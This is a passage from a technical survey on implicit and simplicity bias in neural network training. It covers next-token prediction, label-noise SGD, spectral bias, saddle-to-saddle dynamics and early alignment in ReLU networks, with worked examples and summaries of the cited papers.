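Thrampoulidis analyses the last layer of such a model. The vectors that represent the contexts are fixed, and gradient descent trains only the matrix that turns them into a score for each token. For the loss to reach the entropy in the limit, the tokens that follow a context must get probabilities equal to their frequencies, so the difference between two such tokens' scores must equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The tokens that never follow the context must get probability zero, which is impossible with finite scores.

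The theorem combines the two requirements as Ji and Telgarsky's ray does. If the data allow both, one component of the weights converges to the finite matrix that reproduces the frequencies. The other grows without limit in the direction that gives the largest margin between the tokens that follow a context and those that do not. Suppose "doctor" follows a context twice, "lawyer" once and "run" never. The score of "doctor" ends $\log 2$ above that of "lawyer", while the score of "run" keeps decreasing relative to both, without limit. The loss on this context tends to 0.64, the entropy of a two-to-one split.

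Ji and Telgarsky's theorem does not directly cover this setting, which is neither a special case of binary classification nor of the usual classification with one label per input. The setting is also still far from a working language model. The simplest way to guarantee that both requirements can be met is for the context vectors to have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, and a large body of text contains an enormous number of distinct contexts. This condition is not necessary, however. In one of Thrampoulidis's numerical tests, with three contexts, two dimensions and a vocabulary of five words, gradient descent behaved as predicted. Long contexts also recur less often than short ones, so conflicts become rarer further into a document. A follow-up, *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), extends the question from the last layer to the representations inside the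 model.

Whether such a model interpolates depends partly on the definition. In the limit, it reproduces the distribution of continuations in its training text exactly, so in one sense it fits the data completely. But it does not interpolate in the usual sense of fitting every training example, since its loss stays above zero and its best guess is often wrong. Thrampoulidis still describes the result as an implicit bias, and asks the usual question of which minimizer training reaches when there are many.

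### Noise added to the labels during training

The definition also applies awkwardly to label-noise SGD, because the algorithm keeps training from settling on an exact fit even when one exists. At each step, it perturbs the labels of the sampled examples. In classification, it has a small probability of replacing a label with a random wrong one, and in regression it adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random. The noise is new each time, so the network cannot memorize it.

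A network with two weights, one input and the output $a w$ shows what this does. Let the true label be 1, so that every pair with $a w = 1$ is an exact fit, and let $r$ be the difference between the output and the noisy label at some step. With half the squared error as the loss, a step of gradient descent changes $a$ to $a - \eta r w$ and $w$ to $w - \eta r a$. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - w_{\text{new}}^2 = (a^2 - w^2)(1 - \eta^2 r^2)$$

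Without noise, $r$ tends to zero as the network fits the label, and the imbalance between the two weights stops shrinking. With noise, $r$ is $\pm\sigma$ even at an exact fit, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, each step at an exact fit multiplies the imbalance by 0.99, which halves it in about 70 steps. Starting from $a = 0.5$ and $w = 2$, the weights drift along the exact fits until they hover around $a = w = 1$. This is the shortest exact fit and also the flattest, where the loss rises most slowly as the weights move away.

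All these exact fits compute the same function, so the drift doesn't change predictions in this example, though it can in larger networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that label noise favoured flat minima and that it helped diagonal linear networks recover a sparse solution. The paper's own analysis, of linear networks with two trainable layers, finds two phases. In the first, the noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which shrinks the first-layer weights by the mechanism in the formula above. This takes the network out of the "lazy" regime, in which a very wide network fits its data while its weights hardly move. In the second phase, the neurons turn towards the weights of the true function.

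In their experiments with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, label noise raised test accuracy by about 1.5%, and the networks trained with it kept more of their accuracy when a given share of their weights was removed. These experiments are only loosely related to the theorem, which covers regression with a linear network and assumes a step size of at most $C^{-96}$ for a "sufficiently large" constant $C$, far below anything used in practice.

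Zhang and colleagues call the effect of the noise an implicit bias, and it does favor some exact fits to the true labels over others. But the algorithm computes its loss on the noisy labels, and that loss never tends to zero. Whether this counts as interpolation therefore depends on whether one means fitting the true labels or the noisy ones.

A definition of implicit bias that required interpolation would therefore exclude several results that go by that name. With conflicting labels and in next-token prediction, gradient descent drives the loss to the lowest value the model can attain, and the bias determines which of the equally good solutions it reaches. These cases suggest replacing "zero loss" in Vardi's definition with "the lowest attainable loss" and allowing for solutions at infinity. Even this wider definition would exclude the network in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, which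 could fit its data exactly but ends at a higher loss.

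## Why do networks learn simple functions first?

The theorems on implicit bias describe where training ends. Research on simplicity bias began with how training gets there, because experiments repeatedly showed that networks fit simple patterns early and complicated ones late. Linear regression also has such an order, which is easy to calculate.

### Fast and slow directions in least squares

Take inputs with two uncorrelated features that average zero, and labels that follow a linear rule exactly, $y = w^* \cdot x$. The mean square of the first feature is $\lambda_1 = 1$ and that of the second is $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, so the second feature is typically ten times smaller. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, the error in each weight, $e_k = w_k - w_k^*$, obeys

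$$\dot{e}_k = -\lambda_k e_k, \qquad e_k(t) = e_k(0)\, e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

At $t = 5$, about 0.7% of the first error and 95% of the second remain. The second error takes until $t = 500$ to fall to 0.7%. This slow progress is hard to see in the loss. If both weights start with an error of 1, the loss drops by 99% by $t = 5$, from 0.505 to 0.0045, although the second weight has hardly changed.

When the features are correlated, the same formula holds along the eigenvectors of the matrix $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the mean square of the data along its eigenvector.

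The weights never move in directions where $\lambda$ is zero, so training from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution. In linear regression, the same process therefore produces both an order of learning, which depends on the positive eigenvalues, and a choice among exact fits, which differ only in directions where the eigenvalue is zero.

In the lazy regime, where the weights hardly change, very wide networks follow nearly the same equation, with functions in place of directions. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) writes the gap between the current function and the final fit as a sum of such functions, $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. "Spectral bias" means that $\alpha_i$ shrinks faster when $\phi_i$ has a lower frequency. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time such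 a network needs to learn a wave of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$, so frequency 50 takes about 100 times as long as frequency 5.

The same paper connects this order to which solution the network reaches. If low-frequency functions can fit the data, the network fits it with them before learning much at high frequencies, which leaves little error to drive further learning. The order also depends on the architecture. Without bias terms, the two-layer networks in that analysis cannot represent waves of odd frequency, including some very simple ones.

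### Experiments on nonlinear networks

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. To create the noise, they took MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and replaced either the labels with random ones or the images with random pixels. In one experiment, they trained a network for a single epoch from 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong, whereas with random images, the examples differed about as much as chance would produce. Some real examples are therefore easy to learn from almost any start, presumably because they share patterns with many others.

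Arpit and colleagues tracked the complexity of the learned function by measuring the share of images very close to a decision boundary. An image counted if a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, could alter its predicted label. This share rose during training and was higher for noise than for real data. When they randomized 20% to 80% of the labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

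Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's performance a linear classifier could explain. Comparing accuracies would not answer this, because two classifiers can be equally accurate on different examples. They used the mutual information $I(F; Y)$, the number of bits that the network's prediction $F$ provides about the label $Y$. From this they subtracted what $F$ still adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction $L$:

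$$\mu = I(F; Y) - I(F; Y \mid L)$$

The ratio of $\mu$ to $I(F;Y)$ is 1 if the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. For two classifiers that are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, the ratio is about 0.24.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first matched the accuracy of the best linear classifier, the ratio was 0.80. A classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one but random errors gave 0.31. The comparison somewhat favors the linear classifier, because on this task the experimenters chose the one that best matched the network at that moment. But a gap this large would be surprising if the network had been learning linear and nonlinear patterns at the same rate. The network's early decision boundary may still be nonlinear, because the measure shows only that some linear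 classifier makes similar predictions.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, tested the order in which a network learns frequencies. Their target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. A network with six layers of 256 ReLU units fitted the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. In the least-squares formula, too, the fraction of an error that remains at time $t$ depends on $\lambda$ but not on the error's initial size.

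Rahaman and colleagues also added high-frequency noise to MNIST labels. The network came closest to the clean labels at around step 200 and fitted the noise later, while the validation loss rose. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged high frequencies more than low ones, which suggests that high frequencies need finely tuned weights.

### Means first, then covariances

These experiments describe the function the network computes. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) looked at which statistics of the data influence that function. The simplest statistics are the mean image of each class and the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels and capture shapes such as edges.

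For a single neuron, the order in which it learns the statistics of its data can be calculated. The weights first point along the difference between the two class means, then turn to account for the covariances, and finally for fourth-order statistics. The decision boundary remains a straight line throughout, so the function's form never becomes more complex, even though it uses increasingly complex statistics.

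For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest matched only the mean and covariance of each class, and the other two came from image generators of increasing quality. They trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation and on the real images, starting from the same initial weights, and tested all four networks on real images. The network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, the middle one for about 1,000 and the best one for about 2,000. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, showed the same order, so the order does not require random initial weights.

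This shows that low-order statistics are enough to reproduce early performance, but not that a network trained on real images relies on them. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on altered or artificial ones. One method adjusts each pixel's range of values to match another class. A dog given the colours of the goldfish class still looks like a dog to a person. But between roughly training steps 16 and 4,096, the networks tended to assign such images to the class they had been edited to match, most strongly at about step 512.

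Their other test used artificial images that matched the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks' loss in classifying these images fell early in training and then rose. The later rise shows that the networks came to depend on statistics that the artificial images lacked.

Belrose and colleagues suggest a reason why networks learn low-order statistics first. If one expands the average loss around the mean input, the term for statistics of order $k$ has a factor of $1/k!$, so the low orders should dominate at the start of training. They present this as an intuition rather than a proof, because training changes the other factors in each term.

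### Plateaus and saddles

The least-squares formula predicts that each error shrinks smoothly. But in networks that start from small weights, the loss often has long plateaus with sudden drops between them. The simplest network that does this is a linear one with two layers. It can compute only linear functions, but its weights multiply each other, which changes how it learns.

Let the input features be uncorrelated, each with mean square 1, and let the target be a linear map that acts along three separate directions with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5 (its singular values). In the network, the strength $u$ of each direction is the product of one weight from each layer. If the two weights start equal and each direction has its own pair, gradient flow on half the squared error gives, for a target strength $s$,

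$$\dot{u} = 2u(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

A linear model with one layer would obey $\dot{u} = s - u$ and learn all three directions in the same proportion at the same time. With two layers, the growth rate is also proportional to $u$ itself, because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. Growth is therefore very slow at first, and small differences in the growth rate build up. With initial weights of 0.001, so that $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, the strengths are:

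| Time | Target 2 | Target 1 | Target 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | near 0 |

The three directions reach half their final strength at times 3.6, 6.9 and 13.1. The loss levels off near 0.625 between the first two times and near 0.125 between the last two, and the effective rank of the network's map rises from 0 to 1, 2 and then 3. On each plateau the network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in some directions would still lower the loss. This sequence is called "saddle-to-saddle dynamics".

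Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to other architectures. They first prove that points where a narrow network has zero gradient carry over to wider networks. Adding a unit with zero weights to the narrow network usually leaves its function unchanged and its gradient at zero. They also prove that certain relations between units persist during training. For example, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so their weights stay equal and together they can't compute more than a single unit could.

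Random initial weights do not satisfy such relations exactly, but early growth can bring them close to doing so. If the initial weights have size $\epsilon$, then when the weights along the strongest direction reach order 1, those along the second-strongest are only about $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. In the example above this is $0.001^{1/2}$, or about 0.03, so the network is nearly equivalent to one with a single hidden unit.

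A function is simpler here if it requires fewer units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, depending on the architecture. Linear networks therefore learn maps of increasing rank, and ReLU networks learn functions with more and more kinks.

In a simplified attention model, the separation has a different cause. The units compete, and each grows roughly as $\dot{v} = v^2$, so a small difference in starting size determines which attention head grows first. A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when a unit that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.08.

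The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. When all singular values are equal, the linear network learns every direction at once after the first plateau, while the attention model still learns in stages. Extra attention heads shorten the plateaus because they bring the largest initial values closer together, but extra width in a linear network has little effect.

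The staged pattern is not universal. Large random initial weights generally remove it, and networks with tanh units probably do not follow it in general. It also disappears when one unit can express the whole target, as in a linear network with a single output. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) reports a similar result for deep nonlinear networks with smooth units and one output. Even if the target contains several nonlinear features, they leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the data fix in advance.

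Rawal and DeWeese also calculate the length of the first plateau, which depends on the number of layers that start with small weights of size $\epsilon$ rather than on the total depth. The length grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ with two such layers, as $1/\epsilon$ with three and as $1/\epsilon^2$ with four. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the lengths are about 4.6, 100 and 10,000, up to constant factors.

For deep ReLU networks, the theory mainly covers the escape from the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. This guarantee is modest, since the factor is only 2 even in layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that training then passes through a sequence of saddles of increasing rank.

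### Language models

The low-order statistics of text include the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams), pairs (bigrams) and triples (trigrams). Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond exactly to the moments (such as means and covariances) of the vectors that encode a sequence of tokens. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, on artificial text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies alone. The loss fell and then rose, as it had for images. Later in training it fell again, to an even lower level, because the models had learned to infer the artificial text's statistics from the text itself.

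*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews two further results from 2025. Michaelov and colleagues found that a language model's predictions correlate with unigram frequencies very early in training, then with bigram and later trigram frequencies. Chang and Bergen found that models develop a subnetwork early in training that makes bigram predictions. These findings hold across model sizes and architectures.

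### Does the order come from the data?

Biderman and colleagues also raise an objection to the whole line of research. Networks might learn frequent patterns first, and patterns that low-order statistics and low frequencies describe well might be more common in natural data, or become so through the way we collect it. The apparent preference for simplicity would then come from the data rather than the network.

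The language results cannot rule this out. Every occurrence of a three-token sequence contains two shorter ones, so shorter patterns are always at least as frequent as the longer ones that contain them. Least squares also gives the objection some support, because each $\lambda$ depends only on the data. If we multiply the second feature by 100, its eigenvalue becomes 100 and the order reverses. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) argues that this bias towards high-variance directions also appears in deep networks. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured spectral bias in image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it is sensitive to the low frequencies prevalent in natural images.

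But how often a pattern occurs does not explain the results of experiments that control for it. In Rahaman and colleagues' sine-wave task, every wave was present across the whole range of inputs, and networks still learned the fast waves last, even when those waves were the largest part of the target. Shah and colleagues used data in which simple and complex features each predicted the label perfectly in every example. Randomizing the simple feature at test time reduced the networks' performance to chance level, while randomizing all the complex features left it perfect.

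*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, by Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), isolates the influence of the data more carefully. An image patch is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In patches whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while only the phases encode higher-order structure such as edges. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then tested it on versions with the phases swapped between the two classes. At first it did about equally well on the original and altered images, so it was using only amplitudes. Later its performance on the altered images got worse.

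They then analysed artificial data in which the two classes differ only in their phases. If the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a single neuron that sees each example once needs more than about $N^3$ examples to start to detect the difference, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For a 16 × 16 patch, $N^3$ is about 17 million. If the amplitudes instead fall off with frequency as they do in natural images, the number of examples needed can be nearly proportional to $N$, even though the amplitudes still carry no information about the class. This large difference in learning time comes from the structure of the data and not from how common the distinguishing pattern is, since the pattern is equally common in both cases.

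A more defensible version of the objection concerns correlation. Suppose the inputs are independent signs, $+1$ or $-1$, except that in every example the label $y$ equals both $x_3$ and the product $x_1 x_2$. The average of $y x_3$ is 1, while the averages of $y x_1$ and $y x_2$ are zero, so a learner that is still nearly linear can make progress only through $x_3$. The data determine these correlations, but they matter first because the learner is nearly linear. On natural data, the influences of the data and the learner usually favor the same rule, so natural data alone cannot separate them.

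### A phase of training, or its result?

In these studies, "simple" has meant close to linear, low in frequency, dependent on low-order statistics, or expressible with few units. A function can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. Refinetti and colleagues' single neuron came to depend on higher-order statistics while its boundary stayed straight, and Biderman and colleagues point out that neither spectral bias nor the bias towards low-order statistics is simply a generalization of the other.

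In the classic experiments on fixed training sets, by Arpit, Nakkiran, Rahaman and their colleagues, the networks eventually fit noise as well as signal, so simplicity described a phase of training and not its result. Refinetti and colleagues already separated the two terms on this basis in 2022. They described the "implicit bias of SGD" as the selection of one among many global minima and called it complementary to simplicity biases, which concern what influences the network throughout training. They distinguish the terms by time, whereas Boursier and Flammarion distinguish them by whether the network interpolates. The order of learning does not require an eventual exact fit, since it also appeared in Refinetti and colleagues' single neuron, which received a new example at every step and had no fixed training set to interpolate.

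The early phase can still influence the result. Nakkiran and colleagues continued training until their networks made no training errors, and the linear classifier still explained as much of the performance as before. They also prove a version of this for a linear model in which a fraction $p$ of the labels contradicts the one useful feature. From suitable initial weights, training fits every example, including the noisy ones, yet accuracy on new data tends to $1 - p$, the best that the feature allows. Other exact fits in the same model do no better than guessing. Initial weights also matter in practice. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found a 26.5-point spread in test accuracy across initialization scales among networks with over 99.5% training accuracy.

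Saddle-to-saddle dynamics also suggests how a simple phase could become permanent. The best solution of a narrow network remains a resting point in a wider one, and Zhang and colleagues note that this point can be a saddle or a local minimum. In deep linear networks it is always a saddle, so some direction still leads to a lower loss. A local minimum would have no such direction, so gradient flow that reached it would keep the simpler function however long training continued.

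## When does a network with room to fit every example stop short of doing so?

Training a ReLU network can end at a local minimum that doesn't fit every example, even with only three training points. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove this for a family of small data sets and any number of neurons. One of these data sets has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU units can fit it exactly with the function $\sigma(\tfrac{19}{18}x + 0.05) + \sigma(-\tfrac{19}{18}x + 0.05)$, where $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. But gradient flow from small enough weights ends at the ordinary least squares predictions, which are 0.7 at every point, with a mean squared error of 0.18.

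### Why neurons turn before they grow

The explanation lies in the first moments of training. The network computes $h(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, where neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$. To allow for a bias, each input gets a second coordinate equal to 1, so the three inputs become (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, each neuron obeys

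$$\dot{w}_j = a_j\, D(w_j), \qquad \dot{a}_j = w_j \cdot D(w_j), \qquad D(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k:\; w \cdot x_k > 0} \big(y_k - h(x_k)\big)\, x_k$$

The sum in $D(w)$ runs over the examples on which the neuron is active, meaning its output is positive. While all the weights are small, $h$ is close to zero, so $D(w)$ depends on the labels and the neuron's direction but hardly on its size.

A neuron of size 0.0001 therefore moves at a speed of order 0.0001. That is negligible in absolute terms, but large compared with the neuron's own length, and the relative change is what turns it. The ratio $u = w/a$ obeys

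$$\dot{u} = D - (u \cdot D)\, u$$

which contains no small factor. If $D$ stays fixed with length 1 and $u$ starts at right angles to it, then $u \cdot D = \tanh t$, and $a$ grows by a factor of $\cosh t$. At $t = 3$ the alignment $u \cdot D$ is already 0.995, while $a$ has grown only tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001. It does not reach 1 until about $t = 10$. This is early alignment, which Boursier and Flammarion credit Maennel and colleagues with first describing in 2018. Their own theorem gives the phase a duration proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the initialization scale.

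Which way the neurons turn depends on the function

$$G(w) = w \cdot D(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} y_k\, \sigma(w \cdot x_k)$$

with $D$ evaluated at $h = 0$. This is the average product of the label and the neuron's output. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward directions that raise $G$, those with negative output weights toward directions that lower it, and both kinds settle where $D(w)$ is parallel to $w$.

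The V-shaped data have a single such direction. A positive neuron that is active only on the left-hand point has $D = \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.9, 1)$ and turns toward (−0.9, 1). Before it reaches that direction, it becomes active on the other two points as well, and they start to affect its gradient. Once it is active on all three, $D = (0, 0.7)$, which is the direction of a constant function. Every positive neuron that starts active on at least one point ends up pointing in this direction. A positive neuron that is active on none of them has zero gradient and never moves, and the negative neurons stay small.

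From then on the positive neurons grow together. Each is active on all three points, so their sum is linear on the data and settles at the best linear fit. The remaining errors, label minus prediction, are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A positive neuron active only on the right-hand point would reduce them, but no neuron points that way any more, and turning an existing one slightly leaves it active on all three points. A negative neuron could help by lowering the prediction at the middle point. If it is active on the middle point and only one outer point, its output at the outer point is at least twice its output at the middle, and the harm there cancels the gain. If it is active on all three points, it can only shift or tilt the line, which is already optimal.

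Adding neurons does not help, because they all end up pointing in the same direction. Theorems that guarantee an exact fit for infinitely wide networks, such as one by Chizat and Bach in 2018, rely on the neurons still covering all directions during training. Boursier and Flammarion point out that early alignment can destroy this coverage in ReLU networks.

### Why more examples leave fewer directions

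Early alignment doesn't always prevent an exact fit. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, independently studied the early phase in classification, with a slightly smoothed ReLU. They prove that the neurons that matter cluster around the extreme points of $G$, whose positions do not depend on the network's width. On data with an XOR-like pattern, where no straight boundary separates the classes, their network's loss still goes to zero. This result assumes that a four-neuron network converges, which they checked by experiment. So a network stops short when alignment leaves it with too few directions to fit the data, and four directions are enough for the XOR-like data.

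The number of directions in which neurons can settle depends on the data. If the inputs are all at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, then $n$ examples give on the order of $2^n$ directions. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) study the opposite case, with many more examples than dimensions. In their setup, the labels follow a linear rule plus noise, $y_k = \beta^* \cdot x_k + \eta_k$, and the input distribution is symmetric, so $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely.

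With unlimited data, the pull on a neuron would then be

$$D(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{w \cdot x > 0}\; y\, x\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Sigma \beta^*, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

for every $w$. The noise averages out, and what remains, $x x^\top \beta^*$, is the same for $x$ and $-x$. A neuron is active on one half of the input space, and by symmetry every half contributes the same amount. All neurons therefore feel the same pull, wherever they point. Positive neurons turn toward $\Sigma\beta^*$ and negative ones toward $-\Sigma\beta^*$, and no other directions are available.

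With finite data, the pull varies between half-spaces because each contains different examples with different noise. In $d$ dimensions, this variation is of order $\sqrt{d^2 \log n / n}$. For the two-direction picture to hold, the variation must stay below a margin of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, the distance that the theorem's assumptions keep between the inputs and the boundary $\beta^* \cdot x = 0$. This requires on the order of $d^3 \log d$ examples. With fewer, $G$ can have additional peaks that reflect the noise in particular examples, and neurons that settle at those peaks can later fit that noise.

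### The theorem and its proof

Boursier and Flammarion prove that if $n$ is at least of order $d^3 \log d$ and the initialization scale is at most of order $1/d$, gradient flow converges to a network that computes

$$h(x) = (\beta_{+} \cdot x)_+ - (-\beta_{-} \cdot x)_+$$

on every input that the data distribution can produce. Here $(z)_+$ means $\max(0, z)$, $\beta_+$ is the OLS fit to the examples with $\beta^* \cdot x_k \ge 0$, and $\beta_-$ is the OLS fit to the rest. If the two fits were identical, the formula would reduce to a single linear function, because $z = (z)_+ - (-z)_+$. With many examples both are close to $\beta^*$, so the result is a line with a slight kink. Neither threshold depends on the number of neurons $m$. The theorem holds with probability $1 - O(d^2/n + 2^{-m})$, where the second term covers the chance that all output weights start with the same sign.

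The proof follows training from beginning to end. The neurons align first. After that, the positive neurons are active on exactly the examples where $\beta^* \cdot x_k$ is positive, and the negative neurons are active on the others. No example then affects both groups, so training splits into two separate problems.

Within each group, every neuron is active on all of the group's examples, so the group's combined weight vector, $\hat\beta = \sum_i a_i w_i$, acts as a linear model. It grows slowly from its tiny initial size, then quickly, and approaches the OLS fit to its half of the data. Most of the technical work in this step is showing that no neuron turns far enough to become inactive on one of its own group's examples or active on one of the other group's.

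The last step shows that the network stays near the OLS fit. There, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times the group's loss in excess of its OLS value (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). The excess loss therefore shrinks exponentially, and the weights move too little from then on for any neuron to change the examples on which it is active. The noise in the labels no longer has any effect, because the OLS errors $r_k$ satisfy $\sum_k r_k x_k = 0$ over the group's examples, and this sum, divided by $n$, is the pull $D$ on each of the group's neurons.

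### What the experiments found

Boursier and Flammarion's main experiment uses Gaussian inputs and Gaussian initial weights, which removes two of the theorem's artificial assumptions. The network has 10,000 neurons, five input dimensions and 60,000 weights. The noise variance is 0.09. Each run takes eight million SGD steps on batches of 32 examples, or about 85,000 passes through the data for a training set of 3,000.

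When the training set is small, the network interpolates it, and its test loss is well above that of OLS. From about 3,000 examples on, the network no longer interpolates, and its test loss is close to the noise variance. Boursier and Flammarion call the number of examples at which this change occurs the optimization threshold. They also measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's direction and the OLS solution. Its absolute value was above 0.9 for 31% of the neurons at 500 examples and for 91% at 5,000.

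The results match the theorem closely but not exactly. Past the threshold, the training loss is slightly lower than that of OLS and the test loss is slightly higher. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the few neurons that fail to align in time and later grow to fit a handful of examples.

Further runs varied the dimension, the rule behind the labels, the activation function and the optimizer.

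| Setting | Interpolation stops at about | Test loss near the noise level from about |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, $d = 5$, ReLU | 2,000 examples | 3,000 |
| Linear rule, $d = 10$, ReLU | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Rule made of five ReLU units, $d = 5$ | 2,000 | 17,000 |
| Linear rule, $d = 5$, GeLU | 500 or fewer | No figure given |

Replacing SGD with Adam in the GeLU setting made little difference. The table suggests that there are two thresholds in the number of training examples, one where networks stop fitting every example and a higher one where they find the right simple function. For the five-unit rule, networks trained on between 2,000 and 17,000 examples fail to interpolate and still predict noticeably worse than they could.

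Two values of $d$ are also too few to confirm the cubic growth. Doubling $d$ multiplies $d^3$ by 8, but the point where interpolation stops rose by a factor of about 5, and the point where the network resembles OLS rose by a factor of about 27. Boursier and Flammarion regard the first increase as roughly cubic and suspect that the second was larger because their experimental setting allows additional neurons to grow.

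### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Whether stopping short helps depends on how much an exact fit would worsen predictions on new data. The usual measure is the excess risk, the expected error on new data minus the lowest error any predictor could achieve. For OLS it is about $\sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With the experiment's noise and 5,000 examples, this is 0.00009. Fitting each half of the data separately, as in the theorem, roughly doubles it. Both excess risks tend to zero as the training set grows.

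*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) introduced three categories for methods that interpolate noisy data. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk tends to zero, catastrophic if the predictor becomes useless, and tempered if the excess risk levels off in between. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is tempered. It also copies the noise in that label, however many examples it has, so its excess risk tends to $\sigma^2$, or 0.09 here. The paper reports that deep networks used in practice also tend to be tempered.

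For ReLU networks, the effect of overfitting depends on the input dimension and on how error is measured. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that overfitting is tempered for two-layer classifiers in one dimension and finds that it is benign in high dimensions. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) studied the minimum-norm exact fit for regression in one dimension. Overfitting there is tempered when measured by absolute error but catastrophic when measured by squared error, which means that the fit makes rare but very large errors. A preference for small norms therefore does not always make interpolation safe.

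In Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, the network predicts well without fitting every example exactly. This differs from benign overfitting, which requires an exact fit and whose theory lets the dimension grow with the number of examples. Here the dimension is fixed. An exact fit exists as long as no two inputs are multiples of each other, so the network is not too small to fit every example, as it would be if the examples far outnumbered its neurons. Earlier guarantees of a vanishing excess risk often relied on stopping training before the network fitted the noise, but this one holds however long training continues.

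### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem's most restrictive condition is that no input lies too close to the boundary $\beta^* \cdot x = 0$, meaning that every input satisfies $|\beta^* \cdot x| > c\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Gaussian inputs violate this, and so would most real data. When the condition fails, additional resting directions can appear, though Boursier and Flammarion expect them to cluster around the two main ones. The inputs must also vary by nearly the same amount in every direction, so that neurons do not leave their half of the data while they grow.

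The special initialization makes each output weight at least twice as large as the length of the neuron's input weights. This prevents a neuron from starting in almost exactly the wrong direction. In the earlier calculation with a pull of length 1, a neuron that starts with $u \cdot D = -0.5$ reaches 0.99 at $t = 3.2$, but one that starts at −0.9999 takes until $t = 7.6$. With more general initial weights, a few neurons can be too slow to align before the alignment phase ends. The main experiment's result changes only slightly without the gap and this initialization, so these two conditions seem to serve mainly to make the proof easier.

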